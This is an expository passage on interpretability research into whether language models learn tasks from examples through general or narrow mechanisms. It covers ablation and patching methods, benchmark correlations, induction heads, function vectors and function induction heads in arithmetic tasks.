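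Another way to separate general skill from practice is to change one rule of a familiar task. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) does this with 11 tasks. One is adding two-digit numbers in base 10 and in other bases. In base 9, one carries at nine, so 35 + 48 is 84 instead of 83. Other tasks use a version of the programming language Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, chess with the knights and bishops swapped, and guitars with altered tuning. The method of solving each task stays the same, so a model that has learned the method in general should do about equally well under both sets of rules.

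GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, but consistently and substantially worse than on the familiar ones. Wu and colleagues also asked easy questions to check whether the models had overlooked the new rule. In base 9, for instance, they asked which number follows a given one (20 follows 18). They conclude that the models have some abstract skill but often also rely on narrow procedures that don't transfer.

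People who understand addition also tend to be slower and make more mistakes in base 9, so a drop in a model's accuracy could come from a strong habit interfering with a general method. That habit would still be a narrow rule, and the size of the drop is a rough indication of how much of the usual performance depends on it. Together, the results fit a mixture of general and narrow computations better than either alone.

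Wu and colleagues tested assistants, but Breslow and colleagues found a similar dependence on familiar form in base models. When the rule was simply to repeat the input, the largest Qwen3 model succeeded in one of eight trials, though Qwen3's base models learn this rule easily when arrows and line breaks separate the examples. Writing the strings with 0 and 1 instead of random digits also raised Qwen3's accuracy sharply, which Breslow and colleagues attribute to practice with such strings during training. Because their format may have suited Evo2, they don't claim that it is the better in-context learner. Qwen3's failure is a problem for the general-mechanism hypothesis because the model evidently can copy, but whether it does depends on how the prompt looks.

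### What current scores can and cannot show

Recent models do far better on the original ARC benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, than text-davinci-003 did in 2023, but the improvement can't be credited to next-token prediction alone. Assistants go through later training that can include published ARC puzzles. They can also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, trying one rule after another, whereas text-davinci-003 had to produce the finished grid directly. Separating these influences would require testing the base model behind an assistant on the same puzzles, both with and without written reasoning before the answer.

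Further training doesn't always help with such tasks. The version of GPT-4 that Mirchandani and colleagues tested solved 77 of the grid puzzles, eight fewer than text-davinci-003. Gruver and colleagues found that GPT-4 forecast worse than GPT-3, though GPT-4's different tokenizer may be partly responsible. Their comparison of LLaMA-2 models is cleaner because each chat model has a base model of the same size, and the chat models typically made larger forecasting errors. So the ability to continue a series of numbers, at least, seems to come from next-token prediction, and further training seems to weaken it somewhat.

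## How to look for a shared mechanism inside a model

A frozen model that can both continue a sine wave and reverse a list must already contain the computation for each, but its scores don't show whether it uses the same computation for both. To find out, researchers have to intervene on parts of the network and see which tasks the model gets worse at.

A shared mechanism should pass four tests. The same components should be active in tasks with unrelated subject matter. Removing them should harm performance on those tasks more than removing comparable components does. Their output should still work when a researcher moves it from one task into another. And they should form during next-token training, no later than the abilities they are supposed to explain.

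If the model has a single general mechanism, one set of components should pass these tests for nearly every task. If it has a toolkit of mechanisms, several sets should pass, each only for the tasks that need it. If it has only narrow rules, unrelated tasks should share little except the components that all text requires.

### Removing a component or replacing its output

In an ablation experiment, researchers disable a set of a model's components and measure its accuracy on test questions. The simplest method sets a component's output to zero. Zero may be far from anything the component normally produces, so researchers also replace the output with its average (mean ablation) or with the component's output on a different prompt (resample ablation).

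Removing any part of a network tends to do some harm, so the result needs a comparison. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, also ablated a random set of the same size, with the same mix of attention heads and MLP layers, taken from outside the circuit. They define the circuit's necessity as

$$\text{necessity}=\frac{\text{accuracy without the random set}-\text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

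If a model scores 80 percent when intact, 72 percent without the random set and 24 percent without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is (72 − 24)/80, or 0.6.

Activation patching is more selective because it changes only the information that differs between two prompts. For example, the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" should end with "Mary". If Mary gives the drink instead, it should end with "John". A researcher runs the second prompt and stores the output of every component, then runs the first prompt with one component's output replaced by the stored one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of such methods, write the effect of replacing the components $S$ on input $x$ as

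$$s_S(x)=M(f(x))-M(f(x_{[S\leftarrow \tilde h_S]}))$$

where $f$ is the model, $\tilde h_S$ is the stored output and $M$ measures performance, here the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". If $M$ falls from 3 to 1, the effect is 2. Repeating this for each component gives a map of where the model uses the information about who gave the drink.

Path patching does the same for a single connection. It changes the output that one component passes to another, while the rest of the network still receives the original output. For example, it can test whether an early head matters because an induction head uses its output.

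The connected components that matter for a behaviour form a candidate circuit. To test whether they are sufficient, a researcher replaces everything outside the circuit and checks whether the behaviour persists. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in a behaviour.

Patching every component or connection separately takes many runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the difference between the two runs at each point by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change there. The estimates depend heavily on how the method is set up. Li and Subramani used two such methods on the same tasks and models. On average, the two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23 percent of their combined components, while one of the methods' circuits for two different tasks shared 56 percent.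 If two studies use different methods to find circuits for different tasks, differences between the circuits could therefore be due more to the methods than to the model.

### Moving a variable between runs

Interchange interventions test a hypothesis about what a component computes. Suppose a researcher thinks a component holds the carry in two-digit addition. In 35 + 48 the carry is 1 and the answer is 83, while in 21 + 14 the carry is 0 and the answer is 35. The researcher replaces the component's output on the first problem with its output on the second and checks whether the model now answers 73, the sum without the carry. Neither problem has that answer, so if the model gives it, the component cannot merely have passed on a finished solution.

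A test for a shared mechanism should use two runs from different tasks. If a component stores the number of items in a list, copying its output from a prompt with a three-item shopping list into a prompt about five chess pieces should change the model's answer. When asked how many pieces are left after one is captured, the model should answer "two" instead of "four". Function vectors are the best-known example of this general kind of transplant.

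Causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation of a model's behaviour by replacing activations throughout the network with activations from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is right, the behaviour should hardly change.

### Sparse features and attribution graphs

Finding the same attention head or MLP layer in two circuits doesn't establish that it does the same job in both. Networks can represent more features than their vectors have dimensions, so unrelated features often occupy the same component.

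A sparse autoencoder breaks an internal vector into a small number of active features, drawn from a large learned dictionary. A transcoder also uses sparse features, but it takes an MLP layer's input and predicts that layer's output. In the procedure that Barez and colleagues describe, a researcher trains transcoders to stand in for the model's MLP layers, runs a prompt, and calculates how strongly each active feature contributes to later ones. The result is an attribution graph for that prompt, in which the connections between features show their direct influences. If graphs from two unrelated tasks contained the same features connected in the same way, this would be better evidence of a shared computation than finding that both tasks use the same MLP layer.

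The graph describes an approximation of the model, so any proposed mechanism still has to be tested in the original network. The calculation also holds the attention patterns fixed, so it can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended to one position instead of another. A full explanation of a copying mechanism has to include how the head chooses the position to copy from, as well as what it copies.

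The size of the units ablated can reverse the conclusion about whether tasks share a mechanism. Li and Subramani found that when circuits were made of whole attention heads and MLP layers, ablating another task's circuit harmed performance on a task about as much as ablating its own. When circuits were made of individual neurons, ablating the task's own circuit did far more harm. In Gemma 2 2B, sparse features gave much the same result as neurons. However, few neurons recurred across examples of even a single task, so a lack of shared neurons between two tasks doesn't rule out a shared computation spread over many neurons.

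### Comparing training checkpoints

Developers often save copies of a model's weights during training. In each copy, a researcher can measure how strongly the component shows its characteristic behaviour, how well the model does the task, and how much ablating the component lowers that performance. If the component explains the ability, the component should not appear after the ability does. The copies tested should include the untrained network, since Zhong and Andreas found attention patterns resembling induction heads in transformers with random inner weights. They should also include the last copy before instruction tuning, to establish that next-token training was enough.

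Barez and colleagues report that induction heads appear abruptly, at the same time as a sharp improvement in in-context learning. Timing alone is weak evidence that the heads cause the improvement, because a network learns many things at once. A stronger test would be to delay the formation of the heads and see whether the improvement is delayed too.

Accuracy can also be too crude a measure for early checkpoints. Li and Subramani tracked the open model OLMo-2-1B through its training, but it answered at around chance level for most of that time, so ablation could not lower its accuracy much. The probability of the correct answer may rise well before the model starts to choose it, so measuring that probability could reveal a mechanism earlier.

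### How much overlap to expect

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, 144 in total. Suppose two tasks each depend on 20 heads. If the two sets were unrelated, each head in one set would have a 20 in 144 chance of being in the other, so the expected overlap is

$$\frac{20\times 20}{144}\approx 2.8$$

An overlap of seven or more heads would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such pairs of tasks.

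This baseline wrongly assumes that every head is equally likely to matter. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that most heads can be removed with little loss, while damage to a few critical neurons can reduce a model's output to repetitive noise. If ten of the 144 heads matter for all text, both tasks will depend on those ten. Each task then has ten more heads among the other 134, so the expected overlap is 10 + (10 × 10)/134, or about 10.7. Two tasks could therefore share eleven heads, far more than the baseline's 2.8, without having anything special in common.

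Some components that are shared across tasks don't do anything one would call a general mechanism. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components that belonged to the circuits of all six tasks they studied. Fourteen were MLP layers and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Such a head, known as an attention sink, may be needed for the network to run normally even if it doesn't help solve any particular problem.

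Control tasks can help distinguish a shared mechanism from general damage. One might remove the shared heads and test the model on ordinary prose, and on prompts that look like the original tasks but don't need the proposed operation. If that operation is copying, the examples in the prompt could all have the same answer, whatever the input. If removing the heads hurts performance on these controls as much as on the original tasks, the overlap probably reflects general damage.

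A general copying mechanism should also matter for ordinary text, though, because names and phrases recur in most documents, so it would be a mistake to exclude every head that matters there. The most useful control is therefore text in which copying cannot improve the prediction, such as passages with no repeated words. Removing the mechanism should harm predictions much less on that text.

### How the methods can mislead

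A probe fitted to a network's internal vectors can recover information that the network never uses. The probe is also trained, like the outer layers in Zhong and Andreas's random transformers, so a successful readout doesn't prove that the network learned the computation. Fitting the same kind of probe to an untrained network gives a baseline. To show that the network uses the information, researchers also have to change or erase it and observe the effect on the answer.

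Ablation can make an important component look useless. If two attention heads can each find the right name, removing either one may leave accuracy at 100 percent, while removing both reduces it to zero. A later component may also contribute more only when an earlier one is missing. Barez and colleagues note that many behaviours depend on several redundant pathways. Researchers can look for redundancy by ablating groups of components, or by measuring one component's direct effect on the output while holding later ones at their normal values.

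The opposite mistake is to take general damage for the loss of a specific function. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* used a classifier to distinguish output resembling aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, from garbled text. With only a count of wrong answers, both would have seemed equally good evidence that a specific function was lost. Disabling the attention heads its method selected produced the intended type of impairment in 38 of 42 settings and garbled text in the other four. A more aggressive search succeeded in only 23 settings, and 12 of its 19 failures were garbled text.

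Patching can create effects that are absent from normal runs, because it combines activations that no single text would produce. Suppose a head responds only to two signals together, but they never occur in the same prompt. Patching one signal into a run that contains the other would activate the head and make it look like part of the mechanism. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing the performance measure or the way the prompt is corrupted could change the conclusions. They also found tentative evidence that some corruptions push the model outside its normal range of behaviour, and they recommend corrupting the prompt by replacing words with similar ones.

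### Deciding whether two circuits run the same algorithm

Two tasks might use different heads to carry out the same algorithm, or the same heads for different algorithms. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to compare algorithms without first writing them down. They make variants of each of two models by altering components outside the circuit for the task, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then measure how well a linear formula can convert one network's internal vectors into another's.

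If the models use different algorithms, a variant should almost always resemble its own original more than the other model does. If the algorithms are the same, it should do so only about half the time. Each round makes this comparison once for each model. With $s$ as the number of times the variant is closer over $n$ rounds, the score, called congruity, is

$$1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|$$

It is 0 if the variant is closer in every comparison and 1 if it is closer in half of them.

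Sun and Toneva first checked the method on transformers built to use known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list, and two counted to detect duplicates. Average congruity was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the task about who receives the drink, average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 model family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This matches earlier work that found different circuits in the two families.

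They also compared how GPT-2 predicts ordinary text with how it names a word's part of speech from examples in the prompt. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens. It was significantly higher for closing brackets and quotation marks and for punctuation at the end of a sentence, but not for articles or prepositions. They had expected this because they considered the first two groups more purely syntactic. The result suggests that some next-token predictions resemble part-of-speech identification more than others do, but similar internal vectors don't prove that the model reuses a computation. The method also requires researchers to find a circuit first, so it is subject to the same problems as circuit discovery. A high congruity score would be a good reason to try moving variables between the tasks.

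### Why correlated benchmark scores are not enough

Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a general factor that accounted for 66 percent of the variance in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 percent for 156 models and 10 benchmarks. This factor summarizes how models differ from one another, whereas the general-mechanism hypothesis is about the parts of a single model.

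A general factor in models' scores is neither necessary nor sufficient for a shared mechanism inside them. Suppose every model had one component for copying and a separate one for arithmetic, and both improved with more training. Scores on the two tasks would be strongly correlated across models even though the tasks shared no mechanism. If instead every model had the same general mechanism and it worked equally well in all of them, it would produce no differences in scores and therefore no correlation.

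A model's size, training data and release date can each raise many scores together. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more weights had higher general-factor scores, but leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or acquired knowledge. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one factor explained 90 percent of the variance on five benchmarks among 19 models. After he removed each benchmark's linear trend over time, the factor still explained 77 percent. Release date therefore explains only part of the correlation, and the rest could come from differences in size or data.

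Krakauer also removed the general factor and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, which he interprets as a sign of underlying specialised abilities. Removing the factor automatically produces much of this pattern. The five benchmarks had almost equal weight in the factor, so each model's remaining standardised scores had to add up to roughly zero. Five quantities with equal spread that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. Two pairs of benchmarks stayed positively correlated, which is more informative, but similar training data could explain this as easily as shared components could.

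Psychologists have a similar problem with human intelligence tests. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes the sampling theory, in which any two tests correlate because they draw on some of the same basic processes, even if no process is common to all the tests. This resembles the toolkit version. Another possibility is that separate abilities help each other develop. In a study of 785 adolescents and young adults, *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* found that people with larger vocabularies made greater gains in reasoning, and that better reasoners made greater gains in vocabulary. Both accounts predict a general factor without a single general cause. In a language model, unlike in a person, researchers can remove a suspected common component and rerun every test.

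## Attention heads that copy patterns and carry tasks

Attention heads, which carry information between positions, are an obvious place to look for a common component. Some heads copy whatever followed the current token earlier in the text. Others carry information about the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Both kinds work across many subjects, but they do different things, and researchers initially credited the copying heads with some of what the others do.

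### How an induction head completes a pattern

Suppose a model has read the tokens K R V T K and must predict the next one. If the pattern repeats, the answer is R. An induction head produces this answer with the help of another attention head in an earlier layer.

A head sets its attention weights by comparing a query vector computed at the current position with a key vector computed at every position it can read from. It gives the most weight to positions whose keys match the query. The helper is a previous-token head, which always attends one position back and copies the token there into the residual stream. Each position then holds both its own token and the one before it.

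| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own token | K | R | V | T | K |
| Copied from one position back | none | K | R | V | T |

At position 5, the induction head forms its query from the current token, K, and its keys from the bottom row of the table. Only position 2 has a K in that row, so the head attends there. It then copies position 2's own token, R, and raises R's score in the prediction. If R comes next, the same steps lead from R to V, so the two heads together can repeat a sequence of any length.

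These steps don't depend on what K and R are. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) based their test on this in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Like Lee and colleagues, they looked at where heads attend in a repeated sequence of random tokens, where a stored rule about which words go together would be no use. They also required an induction head to raise the score of the token it attended to.

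The circuit needs at least two layers, because the induction head has to read what the previous-token head wrote. It can also take more than one form. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that in GPT-2 an earlier head finds the first K and copies its position number, 1, to the current position. The induction head then attends to the position after the first K. Both circuits produce the same output, so a test of behaviour alone would not distinguish them.

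### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic suggested that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, since a model that uses earlier text well should predict later tokens better. They followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion weights.

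In models with more than one layer, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens was below 0.15 until the model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion tokens it had risen to about 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training, regardless of model size. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct 500th token about one and a half times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads appeared in the same period, and the overall loss temporarily fell faster. Models with a single layer never formed induction heads, and their difference in loss never grew much.

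In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the models also became much better at completing the name "Dursleys" when it came up again, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter". Both earlier uses of "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley", so a copying mechanism should make this mistake.

To test for a causal link, Olsson and colleagues also changed when the heads could form. They let each head mix the key at each position with the key from the position before it. This replaces the previous-token head, so an induction head no longer needs an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it sooner than usual. These results are much stronger evidence of causation than the shared timing.

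The researchers also removed attention heads one at a time. In small models without MLP layers, nearly all in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with MLP layers, removing induction heads also reduced in-context learning. The researchers considered this only suggestive evidence that induction heads produced most in-context learning in these models, since some of it could come from attention heads and MLP layers acting together.

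Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their large models. For those models, their claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning rested on correlations, sometimes from as few as 15 saved copies of a model. They rated this evidence as medium and named a plausible alternative. The sudden change might happen when heads in different layers first work together. Induction heads would then be only one of several circuits that form at that time, and a large model has room for many others.

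"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes attention heads in large models that do more than copy text literally. In one test, the model read lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", in which the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. One induction head put about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines of the same type as the current line, even when a line of a different type shared a word with it. Attention spread evenly over the four equally common types would put about 25 percent there. When the same sentence appeared in English, French and German, another head attended to the word in the earlier language that corresponded to the next word of the translation.

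These heads suggest that the same circuit can match meanings as well as exact tokens if earlier layers have given similar things similar vectors. But Olsson and colleagues call these examples anecdotal, and the translation head scored only 0.20 on their measure of copying, compared with 0.89 for a head that copies literally. Later layers may need to process the translation head's output further before it becomes a translated word.

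### Function vectors

A model cannot complete the prompt "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:" by copying, because Lima does not appear in it. The model has to work out from the examples that the task is to name capitals, and then apply this to Peru. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the components that carry information about the task to where the model uses it.

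Their main model was GPT-J, an open base model with 6 billion weights and 448 attention heads. For each task, they ran the model on 100 prompts with ten correct examples each, and averaged the output of every head at the last token. Write $\bar a_h^{\,t}$ for the average output of head $h$ on task $t$. They then made prompts in which the answers were shuffled among the examples, so that the task was no longer clear. While the model processed such a prompt $\tilde p$, they replaced the output of one head with its average and measured how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rose:

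$$\text{effect}(h)=P(y\mid \tilde p,\; a_h:=\bar a_h^{\,t})-P(y\mid \tilde p)$$

Suppose the model gives "small" a probability of 5 percent as the opposite of "big" after shuffled examples, and 12 percent once the average output of one head is in place. The effect of that head is then 7 percentage points. Todd and colleagues averaged the effects over 18 tasks and kept $\mathcal{A}$, the ten heads with the largest averages. The function vector for a task is the sum of their average outputs:

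$$v_t=\sum_{h\in\mathcal{A}}\bar a_h^{\,t}$$

The same ten heads produce a different vector for each task. The researchers added this vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over six tasks: giving antonyms, capitalising words, naming capitals, translating into French, and forming past tenses and plurals.

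| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples plus vector | No examples | No examples plus vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion weights | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

These figures cover only questions that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. On 34 further tasks without examples, the vectors gave 46.1 percent for GPT-J and 74.2 percent for the largest Llama 2.

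The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After the prompt 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gave an antonym of x 1.5 percent of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2 percent of the time with it. With the French vector, GPT-J sometimes finished the whole sentence in French, although the vector was derived from single-word examples.

The method's accuracy varied by task. In a breakdown for GPT-J without examples, it ranged from 83.2 percent for capitals to 19.7 percent for past tenses. The vector had little effect on four tasks: changing a capital letter to lower case, naming an athlete's sport, giving synonyms, and judging whether a film review was positive. The researchers did not try the method on tasks that the model did poorly on even with examples.

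### What the vector does in later layers

A simpler explanation would be that the function vector just moves one word's vector to another's. A fixed step might, for instance, lead from every country to its capital. Antonyms rule this out as a general account. If adding $v$ turned "big" into "small", adding it to "small" would have to give "big" again, so that

$$w+v=w' \quad\text{and}\quad w'+v=w$$

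If addition alone turned a word into its antonym, the same vector $v$ could work in both directions only if $v$ were zero. One antonym vector does work in both directions, so the layers after it must do more than addition. The vector also has almost no effect when researchers add it in the last layers, where little computation remains. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers the task but does not carry it out.

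They also tried to build new tasks by adding and subtracting vectors. For example, they took the vector for "give the capital of the first country in the list", subtracted "copy the first item" and added "copy the last item", to get a vector for "give the capital of the last country". With this vector, the model answered correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent when GPT-J was given ten worked examples of the combined task. For translating the last word into French, however, accuracy was only 6 percent with the constructed vector and 45 percent with the examples. Where the arithmetic works, it suggests that the model uses separate mechanisms to select an item and to transform it, as expected under the toolkit version.

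Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, independently found much the same thing with a simpler method. In a prompt like "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", they copied the whole residual stream at the last arrow, halfway up the network, rather than the output of particular heads. They then inserted this vector in the same place while the model processed a new word and an arrow without any examples. They extracted the vector with an unrelated final word, such as "Plum" instead of "Corn", so that it could not contain the answer.

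In models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights, inserting the vector preserved about 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy that the examples gave, over 18 tasks. Without the vector, the models reached only 10 to 20 percent of that accuracy. Hendel and colleagues then tested a vector that conflicted with the examples. The prompt showed how to give the next letter of the alphabet, while the inserted vector came from prompts about capital letters. The model capitalised the letter 77 percent of the time, so by that point in the network it was relying mostly on the vector rather than the examples. All their tasks had single-token answers, and they do not explain how the vector forms or how later layers use it.

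### Which heads matter for learning from examples

By 2023, there were two explanations of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them in 12 base models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They gave every attention head two scores. The induction score is the share of the head's attention that goes to the right place in a repeated random sequence. The function-vector score is the effect that Todd and colleagues used to choose their heads.

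In seven of the models, the top 2 percent of heads by induction score and the top 2 percent by function-vector score had no heads in common. In the other five, the overlap was 5 to 15 percent. The two scores were still related. Function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than at least 90 percent of all heads, and induction heads ranked similarly high on function-vector score.

This correlation had misled earlier researchers. Yin and Steinhardt used mean ablation and measured few-shot accuracy, the share of correct answers after ten examples. Removing induction heads lowered accuracy, as earlier studies had found. But when they spared induction heads that were also among the top function-vector heads, accuracy in models with more than a billion weights fell no more than when they removed random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still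 lowered accuracy a lot, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the smallest model, both kinds of head mattered about equally.

The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because the researchers chose them for their effect on few-shot answers and chose induction heads for their behaviour on random sequences. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this problem by testing on 19 tasks they hadn't used to choose the heads. The heads still mattered on those tasks, which is good evidence of reuse, although all the tasks were short language exercises and some were variations of the earlier ones. Many tasks of this type also need an answer that isn't in the prompt, which a copying head can't supply.

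The result was reversed on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, which compares the loss at the 50th token with the loss at the 500th. In models above 345 million weights, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads, though the difference shrank as models grew. Copying helps with long texts even if it contributes little to naming capitals. The two groups used the term "in-context learning" for abilities that depend on different heads. This counts against the single-mechanism version, since neither kind of head has the larger effect on both measures.

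### From copying heads to task heads

Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven models from the Pythia family through training. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Function-vector heads became noticeable only after about 16,000 steps and grew stronger until training ended. Few-shot accuracy started to rise at about the time induction heads appeared and kept rising gradually. Function-vector heads therefore cannot explain the early improvement, though induction heads might.

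Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. The researchers saw no heads change in the opposite direction. They suspect that a head first learns to find the relevant earlier token and copy it, and that this helps it later learn to extract from that token what kind of answer the task requires. Consistent with this, function-vector heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples, as an induction head would.

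These heads may instead keep performing induction while adding other functions, so that a smaller share of their attention goes to copying. Yin and Steinhardt think this is less likely, because heads with high function-vector scores and low induction scores are important too. However, some of those heads had low induction scores throughout training, which the stepping-stone account does not explain. A direct test would be to prevent induction heads from forming and check whether function-vector heads still appear, but the researchers left this for future work.

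### Working out a function from examples

Most of the tasks above are familiar, so a model may simply recognise them. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025, presented at ICLR 2026) tested six models on off-by-one addition, a task that is probably rare in training text. The examples read "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", so the answer to "3+3=" should be 7. The model has to add normally and then add one more. All six models learned to do this from the prompt, and did better with more examples. The researchers kept the correct answer out of the examples, so the models could not have copied it.

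Researchers used path patching in the 9-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 2, between a prompt with off-by-one examples and the same prompt with ordinary sums, to find the attention heads that made the model switch its answer from 6 to 7. The mechanism they propose has the same overall structure as an induction circuit.

Suppose a prompt contains examples such as "1+1=3" and ends with "3+3=". At the "=" in "1+1=", the early layers have already computed 2, but the next token is 3. At the position of that 3, a group of previous-token heads attends to the "=" and registers the difference between the expected answer and the actual one. At the final "=", a second group of heads attends to the answers in the examples, reads this difference and writes "add one" into the residual stream. Ye and colleagues call the second group function induction heads. Unlike ordinary induction heads, which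 copy a token, they carry over a change to be made to a number.

With 16 examples, the intact model got 86 percent of the off-by-one sums right. When the researchers replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with those from the run with ordinary sums, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six random heads made little difference.

To see what the heads contribute, the researchers added their outputs to prompts such as "2=2, 3=", where the model would normally answer 3. One head raised the score of the next number, another raised the scores of all larger digits, and a third lowered the score of the number itself. Combined with three weaker heads, they produced a complete "add one". The contributions also changed with the examples, and one head had its strongest effect when the examples were off by two. The heads therefore reflect the change shown in the prompt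 rather than storing a fixed "add one".

### Other tasks that use the same heads

Ye and colleagues then removed the same six heads while Gemma 2 worked on four other tasks. In one, the sums were off by two. In another, the model had to answer multiple-choice questions with the letter after the correct one, so that B became C. The third was a Caesar cipher that replaced each letter with the one two places later in the alphabet. The last was addition in base 8, where 25 + 16 is 43.

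Removing the heads substantially lowered accuracy on all four tasks, and the model tended to revert to the ordinary version of the task, for example by giving the correct letter without the shift. The same heads therefore work on numbers, letters of the alphabet and answer labels. The model kept some of its accuracy on the multiple-choice and cipher tasks, so other components must contribute there too.

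Base-8 addition shows the mechanism's limits particularly well. A base-10 sum is already correct in base 8 if no column reaches 8. Otherwise the last digit needs an extra two, and sometimes the first digit must change too. The researchers gave the model 32 examples and tested 100 sums of each type.

| Sum | Base-10 answer | Base-8 answer | Correctly adjusted or left alone, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
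| 60 + 16 | 76 | 76 | 93 |
| 25 + 16 | 41 | 43 | 14 |
| 13 + 35 | 48 | 50 | 16 |

Without the six heads, the model gave the base-10 digits in all 300 cases. It seems to add in base 10 and then apply a correction learned from the examples, but it mostly fails to learn when the correction is needed. This could explain why the models Wu and colleagues tested got only some sums in unusual bases right. The reusable part is a simple shift applied to the base-10 result, not a general method of addition.

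Ye and colleagues found similar groups of heads in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, though one group was weaker in Mistral. In Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, the function induction heads were all in the last few layers, and none was among the heads that Todd and colleagues had identified. The function induction heads may do a similar job to those heads, but later, after the first step of a two-step task is complete. Ye and colleagues do not claim that the mechanism handles every function, since each of their tasks ends with some kind of shift. They also did not trace when the heads form in training or test what the heads do in ordinary text.

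### Selecting an ability or learning a new one

Induction heads meet one requirement for a general mechanism very well, because they perform the same operation whatever the tokens are. But that operation is narrow, and large models can still learn word tasks from examples without most of these heads. Function-vector heads matter for many more of those tasks, but it is less clear in what sense they are general.

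The vector for capitals contains nothing about Peru if Peru was not in the prompts it came from, so when it makes a model output "Lima", the fact must come from elsewhere in the network. The heads deliver instructions by the same route across tasks, but the computation that follows could be quite different for capitals, plurals and French. Function vectors are therefore compatible with the view that models rely mostly on narrow rules, since a large collection of such rules would also need some way to choose between them. They do show that models have at least one shared component for making that choice.

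Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, offer a more exact account of how little a vector may carry. They propose that a task vector acts as a single worked example, formed as a weighted sum of all the examples in the prompt. They prove that such sums can arise in a simplified transformer trained on linear regression. Suppose the combined example has input $\bar x$ and output $\bar y$, and the remaining layers learn from it by one step of gradient descent. The prediction for a new input $x$ is then proportional to

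$$\bar y\,(\bar x^{\top}x)$$

The answer always points in the direction of $\bar y$, so the new input can change only the answer's size. For example, suppose the task is to swap two coordinates, so that (1, 0) becomes (0, 1) and (0, 1) becomes (1, 0). Averaging these two examples gives (0.5, 0.5) as both input and output. The prediction from this average is (0.25, 0.25) for both inputs, although keeping the two examples separate would be enough to tell the inputs apart.

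Dong and colleagues designed one-to-one mappings that a single combined example cannot represent, and report that task vectors fail on them in real language models. They also got better results on a range of tasks by inserting several vectors into prompts that already contained examples. Both findings suggest that one vector loses information in the full set of examples. The limit may be less strict in practice than in the proof, because the layers after the vector are more powerful in real models. Antonyms are also swaps, yet the antonym vector that Todd and colleagues extracted by a different method got nearly half of the answers right.

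Off-by-one addition comes closer to requiring the model to learn something new, because it has to find the size of the shift by comparing the answers it would normally give with those in the examples. The model can already add and count on by one or two, so it learns a new combination of familiar operations from the prompt. A harder test would use an arbitrary rule that no training text could have contained, such as a random pairing of fifty words. A vector could make the model apply that rule in a new prompt only if the vector contained the pairs themselves, rather than just an instruction to use something the model had already learned.

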